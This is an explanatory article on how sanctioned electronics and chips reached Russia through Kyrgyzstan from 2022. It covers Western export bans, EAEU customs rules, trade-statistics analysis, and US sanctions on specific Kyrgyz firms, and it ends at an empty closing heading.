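# Kyrgyzstan's re-exports of electronics and chips to Russia since 2022

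## How goods pass through Kyrgyzstan to Russia

Kyrgyzstan is a landlocked country in Central Asia with about seven million people and close economic ties to Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union, the United States and their allies banned sales to Russia of a wide range of electronics, machinery and other goods with military uses. Kyrgyzstan's imports of many of these goods then rose steeply, and its exports to Russia rose with them. Much of this trade consisted of re-exports, meaning exports of goods that Kyrgyzstan had imported.

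Western law forbade the sale of these goods to Russia, but Kyrgyz law did not. Kyrgyzstan also belongs, with Russia, Armenia, Belarus and Kazakhstan, to the Eurasian Economic Union (EAEU), a customs union whose members trade with each other without customs checks. The lack of checks made the trade easy, but it also makes the trade hard to measure, because trade statistics normally come from customs declarations.

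### The Western export bans

Since 2014 the EU had barred the sale of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to military users in Russia. On 25 February 2022, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/328* (2022) extended that ban to every buyer in the country. It also banned the sale of other listed technology that might help the Russian military. Both bans cover direct and indirect sales, so a German firm may not supply Russia through a middleman in Bishkek, the Kyrgyz capital. A separate article forbids circumvention, but only by people who take part knowingly and intentionally. Exceptions for civilian users include medical supplies and consumer devices such as phones and personal computers.

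The 2022 list defined chips by performance. For example, it included microprocessors with a clock frequency above 25 megahertz and static memory chips above one megabit. Exporters had to compare a chip's data sheet with the list. The list's section on electronic components had no general entry for amplifier chips, so an amplifier's status depended on its specification. A year later, the European Union's *Regulation 427 2023, Russian Federation (Ukraine)* (2023) broadened the coverage by adding electronic integrated circuits to the restricted goods.

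The American controls took effect on 24 February 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, set them out in *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022). Anyone sending listed electronics, computers, telecommunications equipment or navigation equipment to Russia needs a licence, which officials will normally refuse. The rule applies to re-exports too, so a trader in Bishkek who forwards an American chip to Russia needs a US licence. It also covers many goods made abroad with American technology, if the seller knows that they are bound for Russia. The bureau exempted the EU, the UK, Japan and a few other allies from this last provision because they had promised similar controls of their own, but it did not exempt Kyrgyzstan. American law therefore covered shipments from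 Bishkek to Russia, but there were no American officials along the route to enforce it.

### Common High Priority items

The bans soon covered thousands of products, and customs officers and exporters needed to know which mattered most. The EU, US, UK and Japan therefore drew up a shared list of Common High Priority (CHP) items, the goods that Russia most needs for its weapons. The European Commission's *List of Common High Priority Items* (2024) has 50 entries, each an HS code, the international customs number for a type of product. For example, 8542 covers integrated circuits, and within it 8542.33 covers amplifier chips. Investigators had found many of these goods in Russian weapons in Ukraine, including the Kalibr cruise missile and the Orlan-10 drone. The reasons given for each tier below come from the American edition, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Common High Priority Items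 List (CHPL)* (2024).

| Tier | HS codes | Goods | Grounds for listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Integrated circuits | Critical to precision-guided weapons; Russia does not make them and few firms elsewhere do |
| 2 | 5 | Wireless and satellite-navigation equipment, capacitors | Russia may make some, but prefers Western supply |
| 3.A | 16 | Transistors, diodes, connectors, cameras | Used in Russian weapons; more suppliers exist |
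| 3.B | 9 | Bearings, aircraft parts, optical and navigation instruments | Used in Russian weapons |
| 4.A | 11 | Equipment for making and testing electronics | Needed to produce components and circuit boards |
| 4.B | 5 | Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts | Needed to shape metal components precisely |

The CHP list is a guide for exporters and customs officers, and the bans themselves are in other laws. Trade figures based on the list can include civilian goods because HS codes are broad. An amplifier for a car radio and one for a missile seeker can share a code, so the value of trade under 8542.33 is not the value of military chips alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security singled out the nine codes of Tiers 1 and 2 in May 2023, and the 50-code version dates from February 2024, so any figure for CHP trade in 2022 applies a later list to earlier records.

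### One customs check for five countries

Kyrgyzstan adopted none of these bans. The British foreign ministry's *UK sanctions guidance for Kyrgyz businesses* confirms that the country implements neither UK sanctions nor any of its own. Kyrgyz importers must instead comply with EAEU customs law.

Chips flown from Frankfurt to Bishkek, for example, arrive as "foreign goods" under the Customs Code of the Eurasian Economic Union (2017). The importer files a customs declaration that describes the chips and selects a customs procedure, the set of rules for their use. For an ordinary sale, that procedure is release for domestic consumption. The importer pays any import duty at the union's common rate, plus value added tax, and the customs office releases the chips.

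Under Article 134 of the Code, which appears in Vinculum's *Customs procedure of release for domestic consumption*, foreign goods released for domestic consumption become Union goods, unless the release is only conditional. They keep that status throughout the union, so a German chip that has cleared customs in Bishkek has the same status for customs purposes as one made near Moscow.

The trader can then send the chips to Russia under the founding treaty of the Eurasian Economic Union. Article 25 provides for movement between members "without customs declarations and state control", and Article 28 rules out duties and most other barriers. Kyrgyzstan has no border with Russia, so a truck from Bishkek crosses Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan is also a member, so the driver needs no customs declaration at either border. Russia's treasury doesn't lose money from the detour, because Article 26 requires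 members to share the import duties they collect.

Article 29 limits these freedoms by allowing a member to restrict trade with another for reasons including its defence and security, as long as the measure is not disguised protectionism. Kyrgyzstan could in principle use it to hold back dual-use goods, and Russia could use it to restrict goods from Kyrgyzstan.

Kyrgyzstan also has its own export controls. According to the U.S. Commerce Department's exporter guide, *Kyrgyz Republic*, the Kyrgyz customs service flagged dual-use goods in its risk system in 2022 so that they could not leave without a licence. The economy ministry has since put most CHP items on the country's licensing list, according to the FCDO, under decrees that include two from late 2024. EAEU rules forbid Kyrgyzstan to restrict trade with Russia in goods outside that list. The licensing system is weak in one respect, because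 exporters present the licence with their customs declaration, and goods bound for Russia do not ordinarily need a declaration. Officials can also track controlled goods through electronic invoices, consignment notes and product codes, but these depend on traders completing the paperwork honestly.

### How statisticians count trade inside the union

Trade between EAEU members involves no customs declarations, so statisticians rely mainly on statistical reports that the traders themselves file. No customs officer checks these reports against the goods at the border, and a trader who is helping to evade a Western ban has good reason to file a vague report or none at all. Article 24 of the treaty commits the members to complete and accurate statistics, but that commitment does not make up for reports that traders never file.

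Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023), in *The Eurasian roundabout*, a study of trade into Russia through its neighbours, judged records of trade within the union likely to be incomplete. Erica Marat of the National Defense University in Washington said in the Kyiv Independent's *Kyrgyzstan's trade is booming as Russia masters sanctions circumvention* that countries on the route often log goods with an unknown origin and an unknown destination. Such goods may be counted in the national totals but not in exports to Russia.

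### Parallel imports

In May 2022, Russia legalised parallel imports, which are genuine branded goods imported without the brand owner's consent, the Kyiv Independent reported. Trademark law can allow a brand owner to block such imports, so manufacturers that had left Russia might otherwise have used it to stop others from bringing in their products.

Russia reported 2.4 million tonnes of parallel imports, worth $20 billion, between May and December 2022. That total covers goods from every country, so it does not show how much came through Kyrgyzstan. It works out at about $8 a kilogram, far less than chips cost, which suggests that most of the tonnage was ordinary merchandise. Parallel importing and sanctions evasion overlap but are not the same. A Russian shop that imports foreign shampoo without the brand's consent may break no export ban, while a German firm that knowingly supplies banned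 chips breaks EU law even if Russian trademark law allows the import.

### Two routes to a Russian buyer

On the physical route, the goods actually enter Kyrgyzstan. The FCDO describes a typical case in which a Russian importer orders goods it cannot buy directly from Britain. A Kyrgyz firm orders them from a British supplier without disclosing the Russian customer. The supplier ships the goods to Kyrgyzstan, and the Kyrgyz firm sends them on to Russia.

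On the paper route, only the contract and the money pass through Bishkek. The Kyrgyz firm buys from the European supplier and sells to the Russian customer, and the export papers give Kyrgyzstan as the destination. But the truck unloads in Russia, which lies on the usual road from Europe to Kyrgyzstan. The goods may leave the EAEU's transit procedure illegally, without reaching the customs office where they were due. Or the Russian buyer may declare them to Russian customs, since Russia has no reason to enforce a Western export ban, in which case only the statement to German customs is false.

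For most of 2022, trucks could lawfully take this route because EU law did not yet restrict the transit of goods through Russia to third countries, as Chupilkin and colleagues point out. The EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods in February 2023 and extended the ban in June to other technology that could strengthen the Russian military.

Trade that passed through Kyrgyzstan only on paper was common enough for the Kyrgyz central bank to restrict it. A September 2024 resolution gave banks until October 2025 to stop handling payments for goods traded between foreign countries without entering Kyrgyzstan. Authorised state companies are exempt, but the FCDO knew of only one, the Trade Company of Kyrgyzstan.

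### What the statistics would record

A hypothetical shipment shows how differently the two routes appear in official figures. A German company sells $100,000 worth of amplifier chips to a firm in Bishkek. Freight and insurance to Kyrgyzstan would cost $4,000, and the firm resells the chips to a Russian buyer for $115,000.

| Record | Physical route | Paper route |
|---|---|---|
| German exports to Kyrgyzstan | $100,000 | $100,000 |
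| Kyrgyz imports from Germany | $104,000 | Nothing |
| Kyrgyz exports to Russia | $115,000 if the seller files a report; otherwise nothing | Nothing |
| Russian imports | About $115,000 if the buyer files a report; otherwise nothing | About $115,000 if the buyer declares the chips to customs; otherwise nothing |

The German entry is the same in both columns, so German figures alone cannot show where the chips went. The Russian entries would help, but Russia suspended publication of its trade statistics after the sanctions began. The remaining option is to compare the exports Germany recorded with the imports Kyrgyzstan recorded, a method economists call mirror statistics.

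The two sums should differ slightly even when the chips take the physical route, because importers' figures include the cost of the onward journey and exporters' figures don't. That is why the physical route gives a ratio of 1.04. The paper route gives a ratio of zero, and the chips are "lost in transit" because Germany has recorded them as sent to Kyrgyzstan but Kyrgyzstan has never recorded their arrival. Real trade uses both routes. If ten such consignments left Germany and four took the paper route, Kyrgyzstan would record $624,000 of imports against $1 million of German exports, a ratio of 0.62. Chupilkin and colleagues looked for a fall in this ratio in European trade with Kyrgyzstan and Armenia, and found one in 2022.

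A low ratio can have innocent causes. Goods that leave Germany in December may arrive in January. Import statistics also usually list goods by the country where they were made, so chips made in Malaysia and sold by a German distributor may appear in Kyrgyz records under Malaysia. Traders can also disguise goods by declaring them under a neighbouring code that no ban covers, though Chupilkin and colleagues found only weak signs of this. Because such errors exist in any year, the researchers looked for a change in the ratio at the time of the war, and for a bigger change in sanctioned goods than in others.

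Mirror statistics miss more when chips physically pass through Kyrgyzstan, because the German and Kyrgyz records then agree. The re-export to Russia appears in trade data only if the traders report it, and there are no published Russian figures to compare it with.

Growth rates on either route can be misleading when the starting value is small. If Germany had exported $2,000 of amplifier chips to Kyrgyzstan in the previous year, this one $98,000 consignment would raise the total by 4,900 percent.

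## The jump in recorded trade, 2022 to early 2023

Kyrgyzstan's exports to Russia rose from $393 million in 2021 to $1.07 billion in 2022, an increase of 172 percent, according to the official figures in NV's *How Kyrgyzstan and other Central Asian countries help Russia import sanctioned goods* (2023). The Open Dialogue Foundation, an advocacy group that wants sanctions on Kyrgyz leaders, gives a lower 2022 total of $963 million. This is probably a preliminary figure, since RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, also reported growth of 2.5 times when the data first came out. The foundation calls this a 245 percent increase, but $963 million is 245 percent of $393 million, so the increase is 145 percent.

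Electronics made up very little of Kyrgyzstan's exports to Russia in 2022. All electrical goods and electronics together came to $27.2 million, according to the OEC, a trade-data site that draws on the UN's Comtrade database. That was $20.8 million more than in 2021, an increase that made up about 3 percent of the growth in total exports to Russia. The three largest exports in the OEC data were scrap copper ($86.2 million), cotton yarn ($84.5 million) and rubberised knitted fabric ($52.4 million). The head of a Kyrgyz light-industry association told JAMnews, in *How China exports sanctioned goods to Russia through Central Asia*, that the boom in fabric exports could reflect new orders from Russian companies.

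Kyrgyzstan imported $1.44 billion of electronics in 2022, including $858 million from China, far more than it recorded sending to Russia. Imports from China alone grew by $349 million, about 17 times the growth in recorded exports to Russia. Kyrgyz households and shops bought some of these goods, and Kyrgyz firms recorded larger electronics sales to the United Arab Emirates ($76.6 million) than to Russia. Traders may also have sent some to Russia without reporting it.

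### Chips

Kyrgyz firms recorded sending $612,800 of integrated circuits to Russia in 2022, which the Open Dialogue Foundation calculates as 104 times the 2021 value. The foundation puts semiconductor devices, a separate customs heading that covers diodes and transistors, at $315,700, or 109 times the 2021 value. The OEC's figures, derived from Comtrade, are slightly higher, at $659,000 for integrated circuits and $334,000 for semiconductor devices. Both sets of figures depend on what traders reported, so their agreement rules out little more than a copying error.

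In January and February 2023, Kyrgyz firms recorded exports to Russia of more than $2.4 million in integrated circuits, four times the total for all of 2022, and more than $930,000 in semiconductor devices, almost three times the 2022 total. The monthly average for integrated circuits rose from about $51,000 in 2022 to $1.2 million in those two months.

Kazakhstan's recorded exports of integrated circuits to Russia reached $18.8 million in 2022, according to the OEC, almost 29 times the Kyrgyz figure. By the foundation's calculation, Kazakhstan's exports grew to 74 times their 2021 value. This was a smaller proportional increase than Kyrgyzstan's because Kazakhstan started from about $250,000 and Kyrgyzstan from about $5,900. The gap narrowed in early 2023, when Kazakhstan recorded $4.6 million over the two months, less than twice the Kyrgyz figure.

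The effect of the starting value is clear across the foundation's figures for Kyrgyz exports to Russia:

| Goods | 2021 | 2022 | Multiple | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits | about $5,900 | $612,800 | 104 | $607,000 |
| Semiconductor devices | $2,900 | $315,700 | 109 | $313,000 |
| Telescopic sights | $15,700 | $199,700 | 13 | $184,000 |
| Computers | $370,900 | $2.5 million | 7 | $2.1 million |
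| Engine parts | $22,400 | $7.8 million | 350 | $7.8 million |
| Passenger cars | about $5 million | $15.7 million | 3 | about $10 million |

Car exports only tripled, but they rose by about eleven times as much in dollar terms as both kinds of chips combined. Exports of aircraft parts rose from zero to $1.5 million, so no percentage increase can be calculated.

Such small starting values are also unreliable. The foundation's 2021 figure for semiconductor devices is $2,900, while the OEC's growth rate implies about $4,000. Russia recorded imports of $15,370 from Kyrgyzstan that year, according to Comtrade data on Trading Economics. Depending on the base, exports in 2022 were 109, 83 or about 21 times the 2021 figure. In each case, the 2022 exports to Russia were worth about a third of a million dollars.

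JAMnews gives two growth rates for Kyrgyz machinery exports to Russia between 2021 and 2022: 41,105 percent and 2,343 percent. The larger one is probably an error, because it matches the 411-fold rise that the same article gives for knitted fabric.

The Open Dialogue Foundation argues that growth matters more than value, because Kyrgyzstan's economy is small and growth reflects its government's policy of helping Russia. But a rise from $5,900 mainly shows that there was almost no trade before, and a few private traders could have produced it without any government policy. The foundation also infers that Russian buyers must have paid in advance, since Kyrgyzstan was too poor to finance such growth. They may well have, but $2.4 million of chips over two months is a small sum for a country that imported $9.6 billion of goods in 2022.

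The growth matters partly because cheap chips can be militarily valuable. At an assumed price of $10 each, $2.4 million would buy 240,000 chips. The customs data do not show how many of the chips were suitable for weapons.

### Where the chips came from

Kyrgyzstan imported $10.9 million of integrated circuits in 2022, according to the OEC. China supplied $1.82 million, South Korea $1.64 million and Germany $1.22 million. Imports from China grew by $1.49 million, those from Germany by $1.2 million and those from Taiwan by $531,000. Russia supplied $972,000, and on these records it sold Kyrgyzstan more chips than it bought.

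Recorded exports of integrated circuits to all countries totaled $2.02 million. That leaves nearly $9 million of imported chips with no recorded export. Some went into local products and repairs, and some may have been in stock at year-end. The rest could have gone to Russia unrecorded, so $9 million is a rough upper limit on hidden re-exports of chips that Kyrgyz customs had registered. It does not cover chips on the paper route.

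The Open Dialogue Foundation reports that from 2021 to 2022 chip imports grew by 37,455 percent from the United States, 17,939 percent from Taiwan, 4,406 percent from South Korea and 3,108 percent from China, but it gives no dollar amounts. The United States is not among the five largest suppliers in the OEC's list, so its 2022 sales were below $941,000, and its 2021 sales must have been under about $2,500 for the percentage to hold. The South Korean figure is hard to reconcile with the OEC's data. South Korea is not among the OEC's three fastest-growing suppliers, so its sales grew by less than $531,000, or under 50 percent.

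Imports of semiconductor devices were smaller, at $3.67 million in the OEC's data, of which $2.23 million came from China. German sales rose from about $2,000 to $320,000 and American sales from about $3,000 to $126,000. The customs heading also includes solar cells and light-emitting diodes, so even these sums overstate the trade in components for weapons.

Matching imports to exports is risky even for unusual products. Kyrgyzstan imported 193,536 electric detonators from Canada in 2022 and exported 115,920 to Russia, having exported none in 2021. The foundation suspects that these were the Canadian detonators. They may have been, but the imports cost about $19 each and the exports sold for less than $8. It would be odd for a trader to resell at a loss to a buyer with few alternatives.

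### Robin Brooks's charts of European exports

Much of the public attention to this trade came from charts by Robin Brooks, then chief economist of the Institute of International Finance, an association of banks. In a 2023 note for the institute, he and Jonathan Fortun compared the exports of 24 countries to Russia with their exports to Central Asia, Armenia, Azerbaijan and Belarus. They found that Western countries' direct exports to Russia had generally fallen sharply while their exports to its neighbours had boomed. They asked why anyone would pay to ship goods to remote, landlocked countries unless the shipments were at least questionable. They also warned that they had used only total exports, which do not identify the goods, and so had not documented any violation of export controls.

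Brooks's best-known number is a 5,500 percent rise in German exports to Kyrgyzstan. Kudryavtseva (2023) reported in *Record growth of car imports from Germany to Kyrgyzstan registered* that this refers to motor vehicles and parts. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia masters illegal trade schemes, Kyrgyzstan's dealings are booming* gives the period as March 2022 to October 2023. Neither article gives the sum in euros. If Germany had previously sold €100,000 of these goods a month, the new monthly figure would be €5.6 million. Brooks later analyzed German exports by type in Brookings' *Transshipments from Germany to Russia* (2024) and found that vehicles and parts made up most of the increase, followed by machinery.

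Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* (2024) described the evidence as circumstantial but argued that the boom was too large for local demand to explain. It added that the vehicles and machinery might fall outside Western export controls but were almost certainly dual-use. The EU's ban on dual-use goods covers only listed items, so a truck's usefulness to an army does not by itself bring it under the ban. The paper's charts are therefore good evidence that goods were going to Russia, but weak evidence that they were banned.

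Chupilkin and colleagues found that combined EU, UK and US exports to Kyrgyzstan in March to December 2022 were 3.5 times their average for the same months of 2017 to 2021, after adjustment for inflation. German exports were 5.2 times their average, American 2.2 times and Chinese 2.1 times. The researchers estimated the additional Western exports to Kyrgyzstan and Armenia at 8 to 11 percent of each country's GDP, at an annual rate. For Kyrgyzstan, with a GDP of about $10.5 billion, that implies roughly $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion a year in goods of all kinds, including many that were not banned.

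### Comparing sanctioned goods with other goods

A boom in exports to Kyrgyzstan might have causes other than re-export to Russia. For example, many Russians moved to neighbouring countries in 2022, and they needed phones and furniture. Chupilkin and colleagues therefore used triple differencing, which combines three comparisons: before and after sanctions, sanctioned goods against other goods, and Russia's neighbours against the rest of the world.

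Suppose EU exports of sanctioned goods to the neighbours doubled, exports of other goods to them rose by 50 percent, and exports of both to the rest of the world stayed flat. The general boom would account for a 50 percent rise in sanctioned goods. The method measures the growth beyond that, which is a factor of 2 ÷ 1.5, or about 33 percent. If exports of sanctioned goods to the rest of the world had also grown faster than exports of other goods, the method would subtract that difference too.

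The researchers estimated the following equation on monthly exports under thousands of six-digit HS codes:

log X(p,i,t) = β₁·S(p,t)·Russia(i) + β₂·S(p,t)·Three(i) + β₃·S(p,t)·Georgia(i) + α(p,i) + α(p,t) + α(i,t) + ε(p,i,t)

X is the value of exports of product p to destination i in month t. S equals 1 once the EU has sanctioned the product and 0 otherwise, and "Three" equals 1 for Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The α terms control for each destination's usual demand for a product, worldwide changes in trade in that product, and monthly changes in a destination's overall demand, such as those caused by new migrants or a local boom. ε is the remaining random variation. The coefficient β₂ measures the extra growth in exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries.

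For exports from the EU and UK, β₂ was 0.286, which Chupilkin and colleagues describe as about 30 percent. Because the coefficients are differences in logarithms, the exact conversion is 33 percent. Reading a coefficient directly as a percentage is less accurate for large values. They describe the fall in sanctioned exports to Russia, beyond the general fall in trade, as about 80 percent, but the coefficient of −0.785 converts to 54 percent.

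Several checks support the link to sanctions. Exports of the two groups of goods to the three countries followed similar trends before the war. A gap opened in March 2022, widened until the end of the summer and then levelled off. Georgia, which also received many Russian migrants but is outside the EAEU, had no significant extra rise in sanctioned goods. The researchers also did not find the pattern in Azerbaijan, Mongolia or Turkey.

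The evidence from US exports is weaker. The estimated extra rise in sanctioned US goods sent to the three countries was about 15 percent. Separating out unsanctioned goods that closely resembled sanctioned ones reduced the estimate to 6 percent, and it was no longer statistically significant. The United States was also a minor supplier, and its exports to the region in 2021 were less than 16 percent of the combined total from the EU and UK.

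Chupilkin and colleagues then applied the same method to exports from the three countries to Russia. They report that dual-use and industrial goods rose by an extra 90 percent compared with other goods, though the exact conversions are 145 percent for dual-use goods and 124 percent for industrial goods. Luxury goods had no extra rise. One would expect this pattern if traders were supplying Russian factories. But part of the rise in dual-use goods came from their average value per unit, which rose by an extra 61 percent, either because Russian buyers paid more or because traders switched to more expensive products. The quantity therefore grew by much less than the value, perhaps by an extra 50 percent or so.

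The equation pools all three countries, so none of these estimates is for Kyrgyzstan alone. It also weights small and large product lines equally, so the extra 33 percent is an average across product lines, and a few of them could account for most of the trade by value.

### How much lost trade the detour replaced

EU, UK and US exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries were $4.3 billion higher in March to December 2022 than the average for the same months of 2017 to 2021. That increase equalled less than 10 percent of the $46 billion fall in direct exports of these goods to Russia. The $4.3 billion figure overstates the trade in banned goods, because Chupilkin and colleagues counted a whole product code as sanctioned if the EU had banned any part of it. They counted clothing codes as sanctioned, for example, because the EU had banned garments above a certain price.

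Rerouting mattered far more for some products. In more than 230 product codes, exports to the three countries rose by over half the amount that exports to Russia fell. EU and UK exports of portable computers to the three countries rose from $28 million to $143 million, while direct exports to Russia fell by only $49 million. Kazakhstan and Armenia accounted for most of the increase in portable computers.

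Recorded exports of sanctioned goods from the three countries to Russia grew by $3.6 billion over the same period. Kyrgyzstan's total exports to Russia, including copper and cotton, were $1.07 billion in 2022, so it accounted for at most 30 percent of this growth and probably much less. Many of the goods may also have been Chinese. China's exports of the same product codes to the three countries rose by $4.6 billion, a larger increase than the West's, and China had banned none of them.

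Brooks estimates that much more of the lost trade was replaced. In 2024 he wrote for Brookings that shipments through third countries offset at least half of the fall in direct Western exports to Russia, and his Brookings study of German exports put the offset at around 90 percent. The difference is mainly because the German estimate includes Turkey, a large economy with its own demand for German goods. For vehicles and parts, the offset was about 40 percent through five countries in Central Asia and the Caucasus, and 160 percent with Turkey added. Brooks also used later data and counted all goods, not just those the EU had banned. His figures and the estimate of under 10 percent can both be right, but only the lower one is limited to goods on the sanctions lists.

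### Goods lost in transit

The $4.3 billion comes from the exporters' records, so it includes goods that went to Kyrgyzstan only on paper, which Brooks calls "false invoicing". His charts for Brookings show that Czech and Hungarian exports to Kyrgyzstan surged after the invasion, while Kyrgyzstan recorded no matching rise in imports. Brooks's *The Madness of EU Transshipments to Russia* (2026) shows that similar gaps persisted for Germany and Italy, while Poland and Lithuania had largely ended theirs.

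Chupilkin and colleagues compared recorded imports with recorded exports in EU and UK trade with Armenia and Kyrgyzstan. The ratio of imports to exports was fairly stable, and close to one, from 2017 to 2021. In March to December 2022 it fell by around 50 percentage points for sanctioned goods, leaving $0.8 billion of exports with no recorded arrival, and by about 15 points for other goods. For one type of engine part, the ratio dropped from 95 percent in 2021 to 17 percent.

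The $0.8 billion covers Armenia and Kyrgyzstan together, without a breakdown by country. It excludes exports from Austria, France and Malta, whose data had large gaps. Kazakhstan had not published detailed enough figures for the test, but its overall ratio for EU trade fell from 92 to 74 percent, equivalent to $2 billion of missing goods of all kinds.

A separate estimate for Kyrgyzstan compares sanctioned and other goods from the same exporting country in the same year, which removes the effect of any general worsening of the records. The ratio for sanctioned goods entering Kyrgyzstan fell by about 30 percent more than the ratio for other goods, with a margin of error from roughly 15 to 42 percent. The true effect may be larger, because the calculation leaves out goods for which Kyrgyzstan recorded no imports. It uses the logarithm of the ratio, which is undefined in those cases. Georgia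 had a smaller but significant gap of the same kind, so routing goods through a country only on paper did not depend on its membership of the customs union.

This test would not detect one version of the paper route. Unnamed insiders told the Open Dialogue Foundation that truckers unloaded goods in Russia and then obtained stamps in Kyrgyzstan certifying that the goods had arrived there. If Kyrgyz customs recorded those goods as imports, the two countries' records would match even though the goods had never come. Trade statistics could not show how common this was.

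A follow-up by Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, *Economic Sanctions and Intermediated Trade* (2025), estimated that lost goods made up around half of all "abnormal" EU and UK exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. A later version of the original study by Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov found that after the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in early 2023, missing trade in those goods fell somewhat relative to other goods.

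## The firms involved and their share of Russia's supply, 2023 and 2024

In June 2023, an RFE/RL investigation named several firms in Kyrgyzstan and Kazakhstan that were selling restricted electronics to Russia. A month later, the US Treasury sanctioned four Kyrgyz firms. Studies published in 2024 used records of individual Russian imports. Unlike national trade totals, these records identify the companies involved, so sales by Kyrgyz firms can be compared with Russia's whole supply.

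### How RFE/RL matched the records

The reporters began with a Ukrainian intelligence document that listed hundreds of parts recovered from Russian weapons. Ukraine had given the document to the EU, and an EU assessment of it included customs codes for the parts. The reporters looked up those codes in trade data for the two countries.

The firms were found by searching shipment records from ImportGenius and Sinoimex, two commercial databases, and from C4ADS, a security research group in Washington. Company registers showed when each firm opened and who ran it. Russian procurement records showed whether the buyers had previously supplied the defence industry.

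This method can connect a Kyrgyz seller to a Russian buyer, and the buyer to earlier military contracts. It cannot show where a chip went after reaching the buyer, because Russia does not publish information about its military procurement. A buyer with military customers may also have civilian ones.

### RM Design and Development

Shakir Marov, who had directed a paintball club, founded RM Design and Development in Bishkek in March 2022, less than a month after the invasion. The firm sent hundreds of shipments of restricted dual-use goods to Russia, according to ImportGenius records. In 2022, more than 300 shipments of high-priority goods went to Mikropribor, a new company in Izhevsk, a centre of the Russian arms industry.

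One shipment in May 2022 contained AD822 operational amplifiers made by Analog Devices, an American chip company. Such amplifiers strengthen weak electrical signals and have many civilian uses. Ukraine had found an amplifier of the same series in an Aqueduct, a Russian military radio fitted to the Basurmanin armoured vehicle.

RFE/RL could not establish whether the amplifiers in this shipment ended up in weapons. The match is between product series, not individual chips. Basurmanin radios were already in Ukraine about a month before the shipment, so their makers must have had an earlier supply of Western parts.

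Mikropribor's link to the military is indirect. Leaked Russian government records indicate that its director, a karate coach named Maria Fyodorova, had worked for the Izhevsk Radio Plant, which supplies the Russian military. The reporters found no record of Mikropribor supplying the military directly. The evidence is stronger for at least two of RM Design and Development's other customers, which had sold electronics to state defence bodies under Western and Ukrainian sanctions. An associate of Marov declined to discuss the exports, and the firm's website went offline shortly afterwards.

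The number of shipments is a poor measure of their value. Ribakova (2024), in *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine*, told a US Senate subcommittee that Russia's $8.8 billion of high-priority imports in the first ten months of 2023 consisted of more than 800,000 transactions. The average transaction was therefore worth at most about $11,000. At that average, 300 shipments to Mikropribor would be worth $3.3 million, although the true figure could be very different.

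### Aircraft parts and direct deliveries

According to UN trade data, Kyrgyz firms also imported $3.5 million worth of parts for aeroplanes, helicopters and drones in 2022, mainly from the United States, after importing none in 2021. Recorded exports to Russia account for $1.5 million of this, but the data do not show what happened to the other $2 million.

Some goods never reached Kyrgyzstan. A reporter who did not identify himself as a journalist contacted a Kyrgyz import-export company and spoke to a logistics specialist called Andrei. "The money and the contract go through Bishkek," Andrei said. "The goods go straight to Russia." American goods usually arrived at the Lithuanian port of Klaipeda and continued to Russia by land. By late May 2023, Andrei was having trouble with payments in euros and had switched to Chinese yuan, which caused delays.

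Andrei was trying to win a customer, so he had reason to exaggerate how well his service worked. But his account fits the missing trade in the mirror statistics, and shipment records document a similar arrangement in Kazakhstan. In August 2022, a Latvian cargo company sent more than 250 shipments to ITC, a Russian electronics supplier, "at the request of" ITC's Kazakh affiliate. The records do not indicate that the goods ever entered Kazakhstan. Of these shipments, 71 contained goods under EU export controls, and only seven contained high-priority items.

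### The US listings

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security made the first US listing in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2023), which named Tro.Ya, a company with addresses in Bishkek and the nearby town of Tokmok. Foreign organisations on the Entity List need a licence to receive American goods. The listing took effect on 19 May 2023, although the department's guide for exporters dates it to June.

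The bureau said it acted because Tro.Ya had prevented an end-use check, in which US officials visit a foreign company to verify what it does with American goods, and because there was a risk that the firm would divert goods to Russia. The notice does not accuse Tro.Ya of having already diverted any. Anyone supplying the firm now needs a licence for any item covered by US export rules, and officials will normally refuse it.

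On 20 July 2023, the U.S. Treasury sanctioned four more Kyrgyz firms. The goods and the grounds for sanctions listed below come from its *Treasury Sanctions Impede Russian Access to Battlefield Supplies and Target Revenue Generators*.

| Firm | Opened | Goods sent to Russia | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM Design and Development | March 2022 | Hundreds of shipments, including semiconductor devices, integrated circuits and capacitors | Operating in Russia's electronics sector |
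| Progress Lider | March 2022 | Numerous shipments to Siaisi, a Russian electronics company with the same owner | Supporting Siaisi |
| GTME Tekhnologii | June 2022 | Dozens of shipments, including integrated circuits and tantalum capacitors | Operating in Russia's technology sector |
| Cargoline | March 2022 | Millions of dollars of foreign-made aviation equipment, some of it directly to airlines under US export controls | Operating in Russia's aerospace sector |

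The sanctions froze any assets the firms had in the United States and barred Americans from dealing with them. For three of the firms, the legal ground was that they operated in a certain sector of the Russian economy, so the Treasury did not need to show that their goods had reached a weapons factory. It did report that RM Design and Development had supplied companies that sold electronics to Russian defence firms.

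Six of the companies sanctioned that day, including Russian buyers, had appeared in RFE/RL's investigation, according to bne IntelliNews' *US hits Kyrgyzstan with war sanctions* (2023). The Treasury and the reporters may have used some of the same shipment records, so their findings may not be independent.

The chips in these cases were components for circuit boards. The AD822 amplifier is the only model that either RFE/RL or the Treasury identified in a Kyrgyz sale. Re:Russia's *Southern Corridor* (2023), a summary of the investigation, says Kyrgyzstan had also begun re-exporting processors and controllers. It says supplies of integrated circuits grew nearly sevenfold in 2022, far less than the 104-fold rise in the Open Dialogue Foundation's figures. It gives no dollar amounts for circuits that would explain the difference.

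The Treasury put Cargoline's sales in the millions of dollars, but Kyrgyzstan recorded only $1.5 million of aircraft parts exports to Russia in 2022. The figures may differ because Cargoline made some of the sales in 2023, sold equipment under other customs codes, or had goods delivered directly to Russia rather than through Kyrgyzstan.

In December 2023, the Treasury sanctioned another Kyrgyz firm, the logistics company Weitmann Handeln Allianz. It had sent hundreds of shipments of computers and disk storage devices to Russia, according to AKIpress' *U.S. Treasury imposes sanctions on Kyrgyzstan- and Tajikistan-based entities* (2023).

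### The Kyrgyz response and what followed

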